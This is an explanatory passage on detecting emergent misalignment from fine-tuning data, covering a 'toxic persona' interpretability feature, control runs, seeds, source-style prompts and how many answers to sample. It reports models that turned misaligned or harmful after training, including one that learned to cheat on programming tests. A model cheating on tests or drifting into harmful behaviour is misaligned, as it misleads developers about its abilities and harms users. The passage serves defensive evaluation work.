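A change inside a model can appear before any change in its answers. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, though the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which also scored 0%. Across the bad-advice and insecure-code experiments, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, and a developer could see the difference from a single prompt.

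To use such a warning, a developer has to know which of 2.1 million features to watch. Wang and colleagues first found theirs using questions they already knew would bring out misalignment. They then ranked the features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features ranked in the top 100, few enough for a person to read through. But the researchers don't know whether they could have shown which of the 100 caused harm without a test for that harm.

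They also describe their case as fairly easy. The misbehaviour was already known and easy to grade, and a short fine-tuning run on narrow data made it one of the most prominent changes in the model. Longer training on several fields would change many features at once. A developer who watched only the toxic persona feature would have missed the problem in the models that became erratic and sometimes harmful after training on ordinary human writing, because the feature was not very active in them.

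### An evaluation that could reveal a failure

Testing the model's answers can reveal a fault that every data check missed, if the prompts trigger it. Suppose a developer adds legal questions and old medical records to a general dataset. Four comparisons would distinguish between the likely causes of any failure.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and untuned model | Fine-tuning changed the behaviour, for whatever reason |
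| Fine-tuned model and a control fine-tuned on clean data | The suspect data caused the change |
| Several runs with different random seeds | The result depends partly on chance |
| The same question in plain form and in the style of a source | The model has tied the behaviour to that source |

*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that any fine-tuning is likely to shift a model's answers to open questions, such as which tree is its favourite, so the comparison needs a control. To make one for the medical records, the developer could keep the same prompts and have a trusted model write new answers of similar length. Leaving the records out would also shorten the training and remove a subject, which would make a difference between the models harder to interpret. The rest of the dataset should stay in both versions, in case the fault appears only when the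 records are combined with it.

Sampling more answers from one model can't replace doing more training runs. If a fault develops in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that it won't develop in a single run, and no amount of testing that model would then reveal it. The chance that it develops in none of the runs falls to 34% with three runs and about 4% with nine. Nine runs are practical for a small LoRA model but rarely for a large one.

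Prompts in the style of each source should copy its layout, headings, typical names and system prompt, but ask about a different subject. For example, a question about making money, formatted as a medical record, would test whether the layout alone changes the answer. The developer also needs plain questions on subjects that no source covers, because emergent misalignment appears there too. An automated search such as SURF can add prompts that the developer might not think of.

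It helps to decide before training which behaviours to test. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that researchers may be tempted to focus on the traits that transferred and ignore the rest. If a developer tests 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### How many answers to sample

If a model fails in a share p of its answers, the chance that n independent answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which means

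n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the developer needs 299 answers.

| Failure rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low rates, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same number. The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches 85% of them, the number for a 1% failure rate rises to 351.

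It also assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to the same question are not. Paulo and colleagues collected 440 answers from each model, but to only 44 questions. That is plenty for measuring a misalignment rate of 45%. But if a fault affected only 1% of possible questions, a random set of 44 would miss it 64% of the time, no matter how many answers the researchers sampled for each question.

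Showing that the suspect data caused a failure is also harder than observing one. Suppose the control model fails 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model.

The choice of prompts can matter far more than their number. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time on prompts that resemble one of its training sources, but only one ordinary prompt in 1,000 resembles that source. The model then fails on 0.03% of ordinary prompts, and the developer would need almost 10,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With prompts written in the style of that source, nine answers would be enough.
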